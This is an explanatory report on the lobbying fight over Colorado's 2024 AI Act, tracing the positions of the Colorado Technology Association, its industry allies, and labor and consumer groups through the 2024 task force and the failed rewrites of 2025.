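# The Colorado Technology Association's allies and opponents in the fight over Colorado's AI law

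## The 2024 law and the groups on each side

The Colorado Technology Association (CTA) is a Denver trade group that lobbies for technology companies in Colorado. In May 2024 the state passed Senate Bill 24-205, the Colorado AI Act ("the 2024 Act"). It was the first broad American law on private companies' use of artificial intelligence to make decisions about people, such as whom to hire and who gets a loan, an apartment or medical care. CTA spent the next two years trying to change it. Other business groups worked alongside CTA, while labor unions, civil-liberties groups and consumer advocates mostly opposed their efforts. The 2024 Act never took effect. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes how legislators first moved its start date from February 1, 2026 to June 30 and then, weeks before that day, replaced it with a lighter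 law.

### What the 2024 Act required

The Act required both developers, who make AI systems, and deployers, such as employers or insurers, who use them to make decisions about people, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It defined this as unlawful unequal treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system. The duties applied to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that play a substantial part in a "consequential" decision, one that significantly affects a person's access to things such as work, credit, housing, insurance, education or health care.

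"Reasonable care" is a standard of conduct, so a company that took sensible precautions could meet it even if its system turned out to be biased. Much of the rest of the Act spelled out those precautions, and Snell & Wilmer's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* (2026) lists the most burdensome: a company-wide risk management program, a yearly review for bias, and impact assessments. An impact assessment tests a system for discrimination risks and records its purpose, data and performance. Deployers had to do most of this work, while developers mainly had to give information to the companies that bought their systems, the public and the attorney general.

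The law also gave some rights to people affected by a decision. A deployer had to tell them that it was using an AI system and what part the system played in the decision. If the decision went against them, they could get the main reasons for it and appeal to a human.

The Act gave affected people no private right of action, so they could not sue under it themselves. Only the attorney general could enforce it, and the attorney general could also write rules interpreting it. The Act had an exemption for small businesses, with a threshold of 50 employees. The day after the bill passed, BGR Group's *Colorado SB 205* (2024) listed the original start date, which left companies about 21 months to prepare.

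### CTA and how it lobbies

The Colorado Technology Association (CTA) says it has more than 400 members and a wider network of 50,000 "leaders". Meta appears in its *Member Directory*. Its list of "Founding + Annual Investors" includes Google, Comcast and Cloudflare, but also Bank of America, United Airlines and the dialysis company DaVita. A bank or an airline is more likely to buy an AI hiring tool than to build one, so CTA's backers probably included deployers of AI as well as developers, and the two groups do not always want the same law.

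CTA is small for a group with such backers. It had 13 employees at the end of 2022, according to Intellispect's *Colorado Technology Association*, and 2023 revenue of $1.99 million, according to Cause IQ, which compiles nonprofits' tax filings. Nearly all of that revenue came from "program services", the tax form's term for income from an organization's own activities, which for CTA are chiefly membership and conferences. It reported no income from grants or contributions. The investor list doesn't give amounts, so it is unclear how much of the budget depends on Google or Comcast.

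The Colorado Technology Association's *Board of Directors* includes executives from Oracle, Comcast and Accenture. It also includes two government officials: David Edinger, the state's chief information officer, who runs the Governor's Office of Information Technology, and Suma Nallapati, Denver's chief information officer. Michael McReynolds, from Edinger's office, criticized the 2024 bill for measures that "may not be feasible or effective". No public evidence connects that criticism to the association, but the governor's technology staff and the trade group plainly knew each other.

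Brittany Morris Saunders became the association's president and chief executive in December 2023, four months before the bill was introduced. BizWest's *Colorado Technology Association appoints new CEO* (2023) reported that she came from Amazon, where she was head of community affairs, and had earlier been president of Sewald Hanfling, a Denver consulting firm. Rocky Mountain Voice still quoted her as chief executive after the 2025 legislative session. By August 2026, the staff list on Colorado Technology Association's *About* page named no chief executive, but no report of her departure has surfaced.

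The Colorado Technology Association (CTA) hires outside firms to lobby. Capitol Solutions represented it on the 2024 bill, and its government affairs consultant is now Sewald Hanfling, Morris Saunders's former firm. CTA holds free "Tech Affairs Briefings", where members hear about pending policy. It also made joint proposals on the AI law. Mark Champoux (2024) presented *Proposals to Improve SB24-205* to a state task force that December on behalf of CTA "and its partners" TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce.

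### The allies

The Colorado Chamber of Commerce is the statewide business lobby, and its members extend well beyond the technology industry. In a joint opinion piece, *From pause to possibility* (Colorado Politics, 2025), the Chamber and CTA said they represent thousands of companies, "from startups to global brands". The Chamber also runs a separate group for technology policy. According to the Chamber's *Technology Alliance* page, the group's purpose is to stop technology legislation that makes Colorado less competitive with other states.

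TechNet works nationally. Its *AI Impact Task Force Presentation* (2024) lists over 90 member companies with 4.5 million employees, an office in Denver and several elsewhere, and work on 761 bills across 45 states that year. Because a law passed in one state can become the draft for the next, TechNet had a reason to care about Colorado that a purely local company might not share.

Chamber of Progress and the Business Software Alliance (BSA) were looser allies that pressed for changes in the same direction, but CTA did not list them as partners. Chamber of Progress (2024) calls itself a tech industry association for policies "to build a more inclusive country". BSA represents companies that sell software to other businesses. It listed Microsoft, Salesforce, Workday, IBM and Oracle among its members in its comments on the bill.

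BSA was also the friendliest of the four to the bill's basic design. BGR Group quoted BSA's senior vice president, Craig Albright, as saying that the bill "rightly focuses on high-risk uses of AI." He approved of impact assessments but worried that the bill did not properly separate the roles of the different businesses in the AI supply chain, a natural worry for companies whose customers are the deployers. After the bill passed, BSA said in *Colorado AI Bill Requires Continued Work to Implement* that it would still rather have a national law.

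### The groups on the other side

The Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's federation of labor unions, was concerned with workers whom employers screen, schedule or dismiss using software. The ACLU of Colorado, the state affiliate of the American Civil Liberties Union, became involved with the bill through discrimination law. Consumer Reports, best known for testing products, also lobbies on consumer protection. The Center for Democracy and Technology is a digital-rights nonprofit in Washington.

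All four later signed the *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*, which went to the state task force. It had 13 signatories, six from Colorado and seven national, including the teachers' union AFT-Colorado, Teamsters Local 455 and the American Association of People with Disabilities. It is fair to call these groups CTA's opponents based on what they wanted, but they did not necessarily support the 2024 bill.

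### What each group declared in 2024

Colorado lobbyists must declare a position on each bill they work on: supporting, opposing, amending, neutral or monitoring. FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces the declarations for the bill, with dates.

| Group | Declared position, 2024 |
|---|---|
| CTA | Amending, from April 18 |
| Colorado Chamber of Commerce | Amending, from April 18 (one of its lobbyists was monitoring until April 24) |
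| TechNet | Amending, from April 16 |
| Chamber of Progress | No entry |
| BSA | No entry |
| Amazon | One entry amending, two monitoring |
| Colorado AFL-CIO | Opposing from April 12, amending from May 4, monitoring from May 6 |
| ACLU of Colorado | Amending, from April 24 |
| Consumer Reports | Supporting, from May 1 |
| Center for Democracy and Technology | No entry |

Among the groups in the table, organized labor was the strongest early opponent. CTA and the ACLU of Colorado were both listed as "amending," a label that could cover very different aims. On April 18, the Colorado Chamber's Technology Alliance voted for an "amend" position. According to Colorado Chamber of Commerce's *Technology Alliance Meets During Final Weeks of Session* (2024), it wanted to turn the bill into a task force, which would have removed all of the regulation. The ACLU's later demands, under the same label,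 leaned toward more regulation.

A position also belongs to the client, not the lobbyist. Capitol Solutions registered CTA as amending and another client, the Northern Colorado Legislative Alliance, as opposing, with both positions dating from the same day. The split in Amazon's entries probably matters little, since different lobbyists for the same company file separately. Meta's entries are split in the same way.

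Some business groups declared outright opposition, including the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Technology Association. The last is a national body that shares only its initials with CTA, so their positions are easy to confuse. Several of CTA's investors, including Google, Comcast and United Airlines, hired their own lobbyists and, like CTA, declared "amending". Consumer Reports is the only supporter listed in FastDemocracy's copy.

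### Why labor and consumer groups opposed the bill

The unions opposed the bill because they thought it was too weak. In the coalition letter, they and their partners reminded the task force that labor and consumer groups had opposed the original version, and that many of the provisions industry now wanted to remove were compromises those groups did not much like either.

The original bill let companies withhold any information they considered a trade secret or "confidential or proprietary". Public interest groups called this a red line because a company could label almost any document "confidential or proprietary". The compromise kept an exemption only for trade secrets and required companies to tell consumers when they withheld information under it.

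The dates fit this account. The Colorado AFL-CIO changed its position from opposing to amending on May 4, the day a House committee adopted two amendments, and to monitoring two days later. AFT-Colorado dropped its opposition on May 6, and the Teamsters local did so on May 8. The register does not list reasons, so the link to any particular amendment is an inference. But unions that wanted no law at all would have been unlikely to drop their opposition as the bill neared passage.

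The amendments did not resolve the coalition's deeper complaint. Civil rights law generally prohibits discrimination even when someone took care to avoid it, and the coalition feared that a duty of care would set a laxer standard for biased algorithms than for biased managers. It also thought the 50-employee threshold was far too high and enforcement by the attorney general alone was too weak, and it later asked the task force for a private right of action.

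### The campaign for a veto

Chamber of Progress opposed the bill from the start. In written testimony dated April 15, five days after the bill's introduction, its regional policy director, Kouri Marshall, urged the Senate Judiciary Committee to oppose it. Marshall's main argument was that bias may come from the data behind a system or from the person who approves its output, and that it is not always possible to tell which, or who is responsible. Marshall thought it would be better to strengthen the civil rights laws that already cover discrimination online and offline, and also warned that the disclosure rules would reveal business intelligence to competitors.

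The first argument has some merit. It is close to BSA's point about the supply chain, and any such law has to specify who is liable when a purchased system discriminates. The warning about disclosure is less convincing, because the bill let companies withhold trade secrets.

The legislature passed the bill on May 8, less than a month after its introduction. U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) had asked Governor Jared Polis for a veto the day before, complaining that legislators had rushed the bill through without studying its effects. Chamber of Progress (2024) wrote to him with the same request on May 10, largely repeating the April testimony. The Gazette's *Organizations urge Colorado governor to veto AI bill* named the Consumer Technology Association as a third group seeking a veto. The same article also quoted a supporter in the industry, Bast AI chief executive Beth Rudden, who called the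 bill a "pragmatic and necessary measure".

There is no known record of CTA asking for a veto. That fits its public position, though it could have asked the governor's staff privately.

Polis signed the bill on May 17 and set out his reservations in a signing statement. A week later, 16 organizations sent him a joint letter, *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024). The signers included TechNet, Chamber of Progress, the Colorado Hospital Association and several finance groups, but not CTA, the Colorado Chamber or BSA. They thanked Polis for his doubts, said most of their concerns remained unaddressed, and asked to take part in an interim task force.

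The signers had a fair complaint about the process. Colorado's sponsors had tried to keep their bill consistent with a similar one in Connecticut so that companies would not face different rules in each state. The signers said they often had to watch Connecticut's amendments to learn what would reach Colorado's bill a week or two later. Then the Connecticut bill failed after that state's governor, Ned Lamont, threatened to veto it, leaving Colorado to proceed alone.

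### The promise of June 2024

Polis gave the industry most of what it had asked for within a month. On June 13, 2024 he published an open letter with Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have to enforce the Act, and Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored it. The three promised to revise the law before it took effect, and they named the changes they had in mind:

- a narrower definition of AI systems, limited to the riskiest;
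- a focus on developers, and less on small companies that use AI inside software they buy;
- investigation by the attorney general after the fact, in place of disclosure in advance;
- a consumer "right of appeal" that would mean taking a complaint to the attorney general;
- other measures to make the state welcoming to technology companies, especially young ones.

They also said they were open to delaying the start date so that Colorado's rules could match those of other states.

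Almost all of this favored business. The change to the right of appeal would have removed human review of decisions, one of the features that labor and consumer groups valued most. The change to disclosure went further, because people who do not know that an algorithm screened them have little reason to complain. None of the three signers promised the unions anything they had asked for. When Champoux presented CTA's proposals to the task force that December, he opened with the June letter.

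## Rival proposals to the state task force, December 2024

The legislature created the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force to recommend changes to the 2024 Act, and both camps had seats on it. Its 26 members included Brittany Morris Saunders of the Colorado Technology Association (CTA) and David Edinger, the state official whom CTA now lists on its board. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports, Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, and Kjersten Forseth were also members. Manny for Colorado's *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* identified Forseth as a Colorado AFL-CIO consultant. According to the task force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025), CTA and its partners presented at the December 20, 2024 meeting, where Scherer and Gedye spoke for public interest and consumer groups.

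### What CTA and its partners asked for

*Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024), a 17-page draft by the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, went through the Act clause by clause and gave the groups' reasons. It redefined algorithmic discrimination as a violation of existing state or federal discrimination law, because the groups thought the Act's phrase "unlawful differential treatment or impact" was potentially vague. This change was probably smaller than it looks, since the Act already required the treatment to be unlawful. The draft also narrowed the decisions the law covered. In employment, it kept only those with a significant effect on hiring, promotion, termination or pay, so software that sets workers' shifts would probably have fallen outside the law.

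The Act required companies to guard against "known or reasonably foreseeable" risks of discrimination. The draft covered only known risks and, for developers, only those arising from uses they had intended and agreed to by contract. CTA and its partners complained that the Act expected developers to predict what customers would do with their systems, which is a reasonable worry for a company that sells general software. But a company that never looks for bias won't know of any, so the change would have favored developers who tested less. The draft also made the duty of care easier to satisfy. The Act let the attorney general try to show that a company had been careless even if it had met every listed requirement, whereas meeting the requirements would have been enough under the draft.

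People denied a job or a loan would have lost the right to appeal to a human. Instead, the company would have told them that AI was a substantial factor in the decision, named the system and explained how to report concerns to the attorney general, who could use the reports to spot patterns and choose investigations. The draft also seems to drop the Act's rights to learn the main reasons for a bad decision and to correct wrong data, although the groups' notes mention only the appeal.

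The attorney general would also have received less information from companies. The Act gave them 90 days to report discrimination they discovered in their own systems. The draft removed this requirement because making a company report itself "may be legally problematic," and it let the attorney general demand documents only with reasonable cause to suspect a violation. Before suing, the attorney general would have had to tell the company what was wrong and give it 90 days to fix it. An earlier version of the bill had included such a right to cure, and the groups argued that it would encourage compliance instead of punishing honest mistakes under a new kind of law. Each change is defensible on its own, but together they would have made the attorney general depend heavily on complaints from people who did not know why a system had rejected them.

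The draft also let companies withhold "confidential or proprietary" information, the phrase that public interest groups had fought to remove in 2024. It barred the attorney general from adding requirements by rule and moved the start date to February 1, 2027. One new exemption covered any creditor subject to the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which already bans discrimination in lending. As written, it exempted the creditor and not just the loan, so it would apparently have covered a bank's hiring software too.

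In their June 2024 letter, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez had already promised the changes to appeals and disclosure. They had also promised to put more of the burden on developers, but the draft cut developers' duties along with everyone else's.

### What the coalition asked for

The public interest coalition had moved first. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Coalition of Advocates Calling for Pro-Consumer Updates* (2024) announced its letter on December 10. The 13 signatories were:

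- from Colorado, the ACLU of Colorado, AFT-Colorado, the Colorado AFL-CIO, the Colorado Fiscal Institute, Teamsters Local 455 and Towards Justice;
- from the rest of the country, the American Association of People with Disabilities, the Center for American Progress, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Consumer Federation of America, Consumer Reports, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and TechEquity Action.

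The letter published by Consumer Federation of America (2024) asked lawmakers to keep the Act's broad scope, notices, impact assessments, explanations, human appeals and rule-making power. CTA's draft cut or narrowed most of these.

The coalition's most important new demand was to replace the duty of care with a ban on selling or using discriminatory AI systems. A company whose system discriminated would have been liable no matter how careful it had been. The slides that accompanied the letter, *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*, argued that software needs a strict standard because one biased system can violate the rights of thousands or even millions of people.

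The slides also included proposed wording for fuller notices. A company would have had to tell people which personal traits its system measured, how it measured them and why they were relevant to the decision. The coalition said vendors already give this information to the companies that buy their systems. A company would also have had to tell people it rejected what they could have done differently, as Minnesota's privacy law requires. The slides are inconsistent on this point. The coalition asked for such explanations "when possible", but also said that a company that can't give one should not use the system.

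The coalition wanted impact assessments to cover more than discrimination. Companies would also have had to test whether their systems were valid and whether they risked breaking labor, consumer or privacy law. Its examples of harm included systems that target union organizers and management software that threatens workers' health.

The coalition asked for a private right of action and for local district attorneys to be allowed to sue. The Act already gave a defense to companies that followed a recognized risk framework and found and fixed a violation through their own testing, review or user feedback. CTA wanted to add its 90-day right to cure to this defense. The coalition wanted to limit the defense to inadvertent violations that affected fewer than 100 people and that reasonable diligence would have missed. It also objected to several exemptions, including one that let a company refuse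 an appeal when an appeal was not in the consumer's "best interest". The coalition saw no reason to let the company decide this.

### One applicant under three versions of the law

Suppose Maria applies for a job at a Denver company with 300 employees. The company's software scores each application from 0 to 100 and gives Maria a 38. A recruiter looks at her score and résumé, then rejects her.

Colorado's 2024 Act, *Senate Bill 24-205*, would have required the company to tell Maria before the decision that it was using an AI system, and to describe the system in plain language. After rejecting her, the company would have had to give her the main reasons, including how the score contributed, what kinds of data the system used and where they came from. If the software had misread her employment dates, she could have corrected them. She could also have appealed, with human review if technically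 feasible, but she could not have sued under the Act.

Under CTA's draft, Maria would still have received the first notice. After the rejection, she would have learned the software's name but probably not why it scored her low. She could have reported the company to the attorney general, who would have needed reasonable cause to demand documents. The attorney general would then have had to give the company 90 days to fix any violation, with a notice listing the steps it had to take. The draft did not entitle Maria to have the decision reviewed.

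Under the coalition's version, Maria would have learned in advance what the software measured and received a link to the results of the latest impact assessment. After the rejection, she would have found out what might have changed the outcome. She could have appealed and, if she believed the system was biased, sued the company, which could not have defended itself by showing that it had been careful. This version is the best for Maria but the most expensive for the company, since any rejected applicant could have sued.

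### The dispute over "substantial factor"

Maria's rights depended on whether the Act applied to the scoring software. It applied only if the software's output was a "substantial factor" in the decision, meaning that the output assisted in making the decision and could alter the outcome. Maria's score would easily have met this test.

CTA and its partners wanted to change the definition but had not settled on new wording. Champoux listed it both among the key proposals and among those "subject to further review". The joint draft would also have exempted systems that perform "a preparatory task to an assessment" relevant to a consequential decision, which could have had much the same effect. The maker of Maria's software could have argued that scoring applications only prepares for the recruiter's own assessment.

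The coalition thought a narrow test would severely weaken the law. People often don't know that a company is using an automated system, and companies have reasons not to tell them, because such systems are unpopular and disclosure attracts regulators. Under a narrow test, the company decides whether its software mattered enough for the law to apply. It can say that a human made the final decision, even if its recruiters accept whatever the software recommends. If it decides that the law does not apply, it tells nobody, so nobody can challenge the decision. Gedye told Colorado Public Radio that the law should cover any system that "could influence the outcome" (*As Colorado refines its law on AI discrimination*, 2024).

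Chamber of Progress gave the clearest statement of industry's argument against a broad scope in *Implementation and potential modification of SB 24-205*, a letter to the task force dated December 17, 2025, evidently a slip for 2024. It argued that defining AI rigorously without regulating all consumer software is "difficult if not impossible", and that the Act's long list of exceptions, from calculators to spell-checkers, was an implicit admission of this. It added that Colorado startups feared the law would reach them even where it was unclear that their products affected anyone's civil rights.

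Most of the Act's duties did not depend on the definition of AI alone, so this argument is weaker than it sounds. A spell-checker became high-risk only if it was a substantial factor in a decision about someone's job, loan or other essential service. The argument is stronger for borderline cases, such as software that summarizes résumés. Recruiters rely on those summaries, and a bad one could change a hiring decision, so the Act probably covered the software. A company that bought it as ordinary office software could easily have failed to realize that.

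### The evidence from New York City

The coalition called New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, a "cautionary tale." Employers that use automated hiring or promotion tools must commission a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias, publish the results and notify applicants. But the law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so it doesn't cover an employer that gives a score and an interview equal weight.

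Wright and colleagues tested compliance in *Null Compliance* (2024). In the fall of 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each, as a determined job seeker might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers with openings in the city, the figures were 14 and 12. Consumer Reports, which later signed the coalition's letter, helped with the study and emailed employers to check the results. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

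The coalition's slides wrongly claimed the study showed that companies had "almost totally ignored" the law. If the students found no audit, the employer might not have used such a tool, might have been outside the law or might have posted the audit somewhere hard to find. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell these cases from a violation. The sample also leaned toward employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies. Still, the study supports the coalition's more careful point that outsiders cannot check compliance when employers decide for themselves whether a law applies.

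Later findings on the New York law are also unfavorable. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 public audits through early November 2024, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. By contrast, an industry report found that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking software, which often includes automated tools. Two of the six researchers behind the audit study work for the national ACLU, whose Colorado affiliate signed the letter.

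The New York State Comptroller then audited the city's enforcement and called it "ineffective" in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the right department.

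These failures had little to do with the narrow definition, because companies that post audits have generally accepted that the law applies to them. New York's experience supports the coalition's demand for stronger enforcement at least as well as its position on "substantial factor". Colorado's test was also already broader than New York's, so the comparison is a reason not to narrow the test, but is little help in deciding whether to widen it. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes another solution from the researchers, which is to apply the law to any tool that does a certain job, such as ranking applicants, however much the employer relies on it. Companies would probably find that rule easier to follow as well, but it would cover some tools that hardly matter.

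### The separate papers of BSA and Chamber of Progress

The Business Software Alliance (BSA) gave the task force a marked-up copy of the whole Act. BSA asked for less than CTA did on most points.

| Issue | Joint draft | BSA |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to guard against | Known risks only | Known or reasonably foreseeable, as in the Act |
| Reasons and human appeal | Report to the attorney general instead | Both kept |
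| Companies reporting their own discrimination | Ended | Ended |
| Withholding "confidential or proprietary" information | Allowed | Not added |
| New 90-day right to cure | Yes | No |
| "Substantial factor" | Under review | Must actually alter the outcome |
| Start date | February 2027 | February 2026, as in the Act |

BSA's proposal narrowed the law's scope more than the joint draft did. It counted a system as high-risk only if someone had specifically designed or modified it for "making" a consequential decision, which could leave out software that only advises. It also changed "capable of altering" the outcome to "alters", so the company would have to ask whether it would have hired Maria without the score. Only the company has the evidence, and it has every reason to answer no. BSA's version kept the same rights but made it much easier for a company to conclude that they didn't apply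 to Maria.

BSA also added that a company is responsible only for the risks it introduces and the information it holds. This limit followed from BSA's earlier complaint about the AI supply chain and would have helped members that sell software to employers.

Chamber of Progress asked the task force to recommend at least a delay, followed by separate laws for particular sectors to close any gaps in existing civil rights protections. It offered no new wording. It had seen reports of the coalition's campaign to remove loopholes, and warned that adding more companies to the law so late would be "a recipe for chaos".

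### The coalition's warning and the task force's report

The coalition warned that it would make counter-demands if industry reopened the compromises of 2024. It would try to delete the trade-secret exemption if that clause came up again, and would respond to changes in the definition of covered systems by proposing broader definitions, such as California's, which covers tools that "assist or replace" human judgment and materially affect people. CTA's draft reopened both issues by widening the trade-secret exemption and adding exemptions to the definition of high-risk systems while "substantial factor" was still under review. Representative Brianna Titone, a main sponsor of the Act and the task force's vice chair, had little room to satisfy either side. She told Colorado Public Radio that there were ways to strengthen the law, but that its backers had to weigh them against opposition from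 technology companies.

The task force held its last hearing on January 31, 2025. Byte Back's *Colorado AI Impact Task Force Holds Final Hearing and Issues Report* describes continuing arguments over disclosure, with public interest groups insisting that they wanted proof of compliance and not secrets for competitors. The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force published its report in February. It sorted the proposed changes by how close the two sides were:

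- **Apparent consensus:** a handful of "relatively minor" changes, which the report did not name.
- **Agreement achievable with more time:** which decisions count as consequential, the lists of exemptions, what developers must tell deployers, and the timing of impact assessments.
- **Agreement only as part of a wider bargain:** the definition of algorithmic discrimination, reports to the attorney general, and risk management programs.
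- **Firm disagreement:** "substantial factor", the duty of care, the small-business exemption, the right to cure, trade secrets, appeals, the attorney general's rule-making and possibly the start date.

CTA had therefore failed to win agreement on two of its key proposals, replacing the appeal and restoring the right to cure. The coalition had also failed to win agreement on its proposed ban on discriminatory systems, and the report did not mention a private right of action.

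Positions may have hardened at the end. The Colorado AI Impact Task Force's *Final Recommendations* (2025), a draft dated January 30, still listed trade secrets, rule-making and timing among the issues on which agreement looked achievable. The final report listed all three as firm disagreements. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who chaired the task force, assured members that talks would continue and that the legislature would eventually amend the law.

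## The two failed rewrites of 2025

Senator Rodriguez kept negotiating after the task force reported, and on April 28, 2025, with nine days left in the session, he introduced Senate Bill 25-318 to amend the 2024 Act. A week later he asked a committee to kill it. He tried again in an August special session and announced a deal, but it lasted less than a day.

### What the spring bill offered

The bill contained major concessions to business. It would have ended the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Legislature Fails to Amend Recent Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). In December 2024, the Colorado Technology Association (CTA) and its partners had asked only to narrow that duty. Companies would also no longer have had to notify the attorney general of discrimination risks. The law would have taken effect in 2027,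 or in 2029 for certain small businesses, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *What's Next After Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law* (2025).

Labor and consumer groups would have kept the notices that tell people when AI helps make an important decision about them, along with a narrower right to appeal. The 2024 Act already provided nearly all of this, so their main gain would have been an end to the dispute.

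The Sum & Substance's *In a surprise move, legislators kill bill to loosen AI regulations* reports that TechNet's Colorado director, Ruthie Barko, still had several objections. Her members wanted clear limits on "substantial factor," such as covering only decisions that no human reviews. The bill's right to cure lasted seven days, but CTA and its partners had asked for 90. Jenifer Waller of the Colorado Bankers Association told the committee that a qualifier undid the bill's exemption for anti-fraud systems, so a bank would have to notify a customer whenever it declined a suspicious card payment.

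### Why CTA opposed it

CTA's lobbyists declared their opposition on April 30, two days after the bill appeared, while most of its allies took a softer position. FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025), a copy of the lobbying register, lists TechNet, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce and Amazon as "amending", along with CTA's investors Google, Comcast and United Airlines. The Business Software Alliance (BSA) and Consumer Reports were monitoring the bill. T-Mobile opposed it, as did an association of lawyers who represent employees, presumably for the opposite reason. The only declared supporter was the health insurer Cigna.

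Brittany Morris Saunders, Annette Quintana, Jon Nordmark and Michelle Bourgeois spoke against the bill on CTA's behalf at the hearing on May 5, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025). The Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce also opposed it, although its lobbyists had registered their position as "amending". TechNet asked for amendments, and Kjersten Forseth of the Colorado AFL-CIO was neutral.

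Rodriguez asked Morris Saunders whether the bill was at least an improvement. She replied that CTA had asked its board the same question and would have taken an "amend" position if the board had said yes (The Colorado Sun, 2025). She also said that being the only state with such a law hurt Colorado's competitiveness, and she asked for a delay until the end of 2026.

Those arguments are against the 2024 Act, and they don't explain why a bill that loosened the Act was worse than leaving it alone. Timing may be part of the reason. Companies had had only a week to study the bill, which Seth Sternberg, a technology executive who had served on the task force, called a "last minute, poorly executed patch". CTA may also have expected to get a delay without accepting the bill, which would have been reasonable since the attorney general was asking for a delay too.

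Forseth complained that labor and consumer groups had given industry "90% of what they wanted" and that technology companies could not agree among themselves. Nobody can check the percentage, and the bill fell short of what industry wanted on the right to cure and "substantial factor", both of which mattered a lot to industry. But the register supports the claim that the companies could not agree.

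Attorney General Phil Weiser sent the committee written testimony calling the bill inadequate. *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (Weiser, 2025) recommended a one-year delay if legislators could not fix it in time. Weiser thought deployers might only have to disclose that they use AI, while developers, apart from startups, should do the impact assessments. He also warned that his office would struggle to police so many deployers. CTA could welcome the delay, but Weiser's preferred law would have moved work onto the companies that make AI, which CTA had not proposed.

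### The failed attempt at a simple delay

Rodriguez came to the hearing ready to replace the whole bill with a delay of the Act from February to April 2026, but after the testimony he gave up on that too. The committee voted 4 to 3 against a Republican amendment to delay the Act until January 2027, then voted 5 to 2 to kill the bill.

Governor Polis, Weiser, U.S. Senator Michael Bennet and other leading Democrats wrote to legislators that afternoon asking for a delay until January 2027. It was too late for a new bill, so on the night of May 6 Representative William Lindstedt, a Democrat, tried to add the delay to Senate Bill 25-322, which concerned the attorney general's office. IBM, Motorola and a group called the Colorado Independent AI Coalition registered an interest in that bill in the hours before the debate, according to Government Technology's *Colorado House Fails in Late-Night Move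 to Slow AI Rules* (2025).

The House had to approve the bill by midnight, and Representative Brianna Titone, who had sponsored the 2024 Act, set out to stop it. Colorado Politics' *Fix to 2024 AI bill causes tension, Democrat legislator sinks efforts* (2025) reports that a motion to cut off debate failed 30 to 34, which let Titone keep talking about further amendments until 11:59. The bill died, along with the delay it contained.

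Titone argued that companies had already had plenty of time and would use any more to seek repeal, as The Sum & Substance's *Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline for implementation of artificial-intelligence regulations* (2025) reports. That was a fair prediction, but the filibuster also left in place a law that the governor and attorney general did not want to enforce as written. Polis put AI on the agenda when he called legislators back in August to fill a budget gap.

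### The rival bills of August

Rodriguez's new bill, Senate Bill 25B-004, the "AI Sunshine Act", would have replaced the 2024 Act with a shorter law, mostly about disclosure. Developers would have had to tell deployers how their systems could be misused and what they had done about it, and deployers would have had to tell people when they used AI to make decisions about them.

The bill would have required less of companies but applied to more systems. As amended in committee, it would have covered any system whose output was a "contributing factor" in a decision, including a score that a human reviewer merely considered. This was close to the California wording that the coalition had threatened to seek in December.

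Lindstedt and Representative Michael Carter, both Democrats, led the industry-backed rival, House Bill 25B-1008. It would have let the attorney general sue developers and deployers under existing consumer protection law while limiting lawsuits by individuals, according to Axios' *Colorado Dems split on AI regulations ahead of special session* (2025). The ACLU attacked a "Big Tech Immunity Act", apparently meaning this bill. *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (Oduro, 2025) also treats the bill as industry's but does not name the groups behind it. CTA probably favored it over Rodriguez's bill, though no public declaration confirms this.

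Two Republican bills had little chance of passing. One would have repealed the 2024 Act, and the other would have limited it to employment and public safety.

### The hearing of August 21

The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-004* (2025) lists 26 witnesses in support of Rodriguez's bill, 14 who wanted amendments, three opponents and two neutral witnesses. The main groups had shifted since May:

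| Group | Spring bill, May 5 | Rodriguez's August bill, August 21 |
|---|---|---|
| CTA | Opposed | Amend |
| TechNet | Amend | Amend |
| Colorado Chamber of Commerce | Registered as amending | Amend |
| Denver Metro Chamber | Opposed | Did not testify |
| Colorado Bankers Association | Amend | Neutral |
| NetChoice, a national internet trade group | Did not testify | Opposed |
| Colorado AFL-CIO | Neutral | Support |
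| ACLU of Colorado | Did not testify | Support |
| Consumer Reports | Registered as monitoring | Support |

CTA softened its position, but labor's position changed more. The AFL-CIO now had a bill it was willing to support, and AARP, disability groups and Towards Justice testified on the same side.

Morris Saunders shared a panel with Quintana, now representing Istonish Inc.; Nordmark of Iterate AI; and Adams Price, who spoke for both Aptum Capital Advisors and CTA. Quintana and Nordmark had represented CTA in May, so they were not new, independent voices. Bourgeois returned, this time for CASE, evidently the Colorado Association of School Executives. None of CTA's biggest investors testified at either hearing. Smaller companies and a school official make more sympathetic witnesses than Google, but the schools had real reason to worry because they would have had to comply as deployers.

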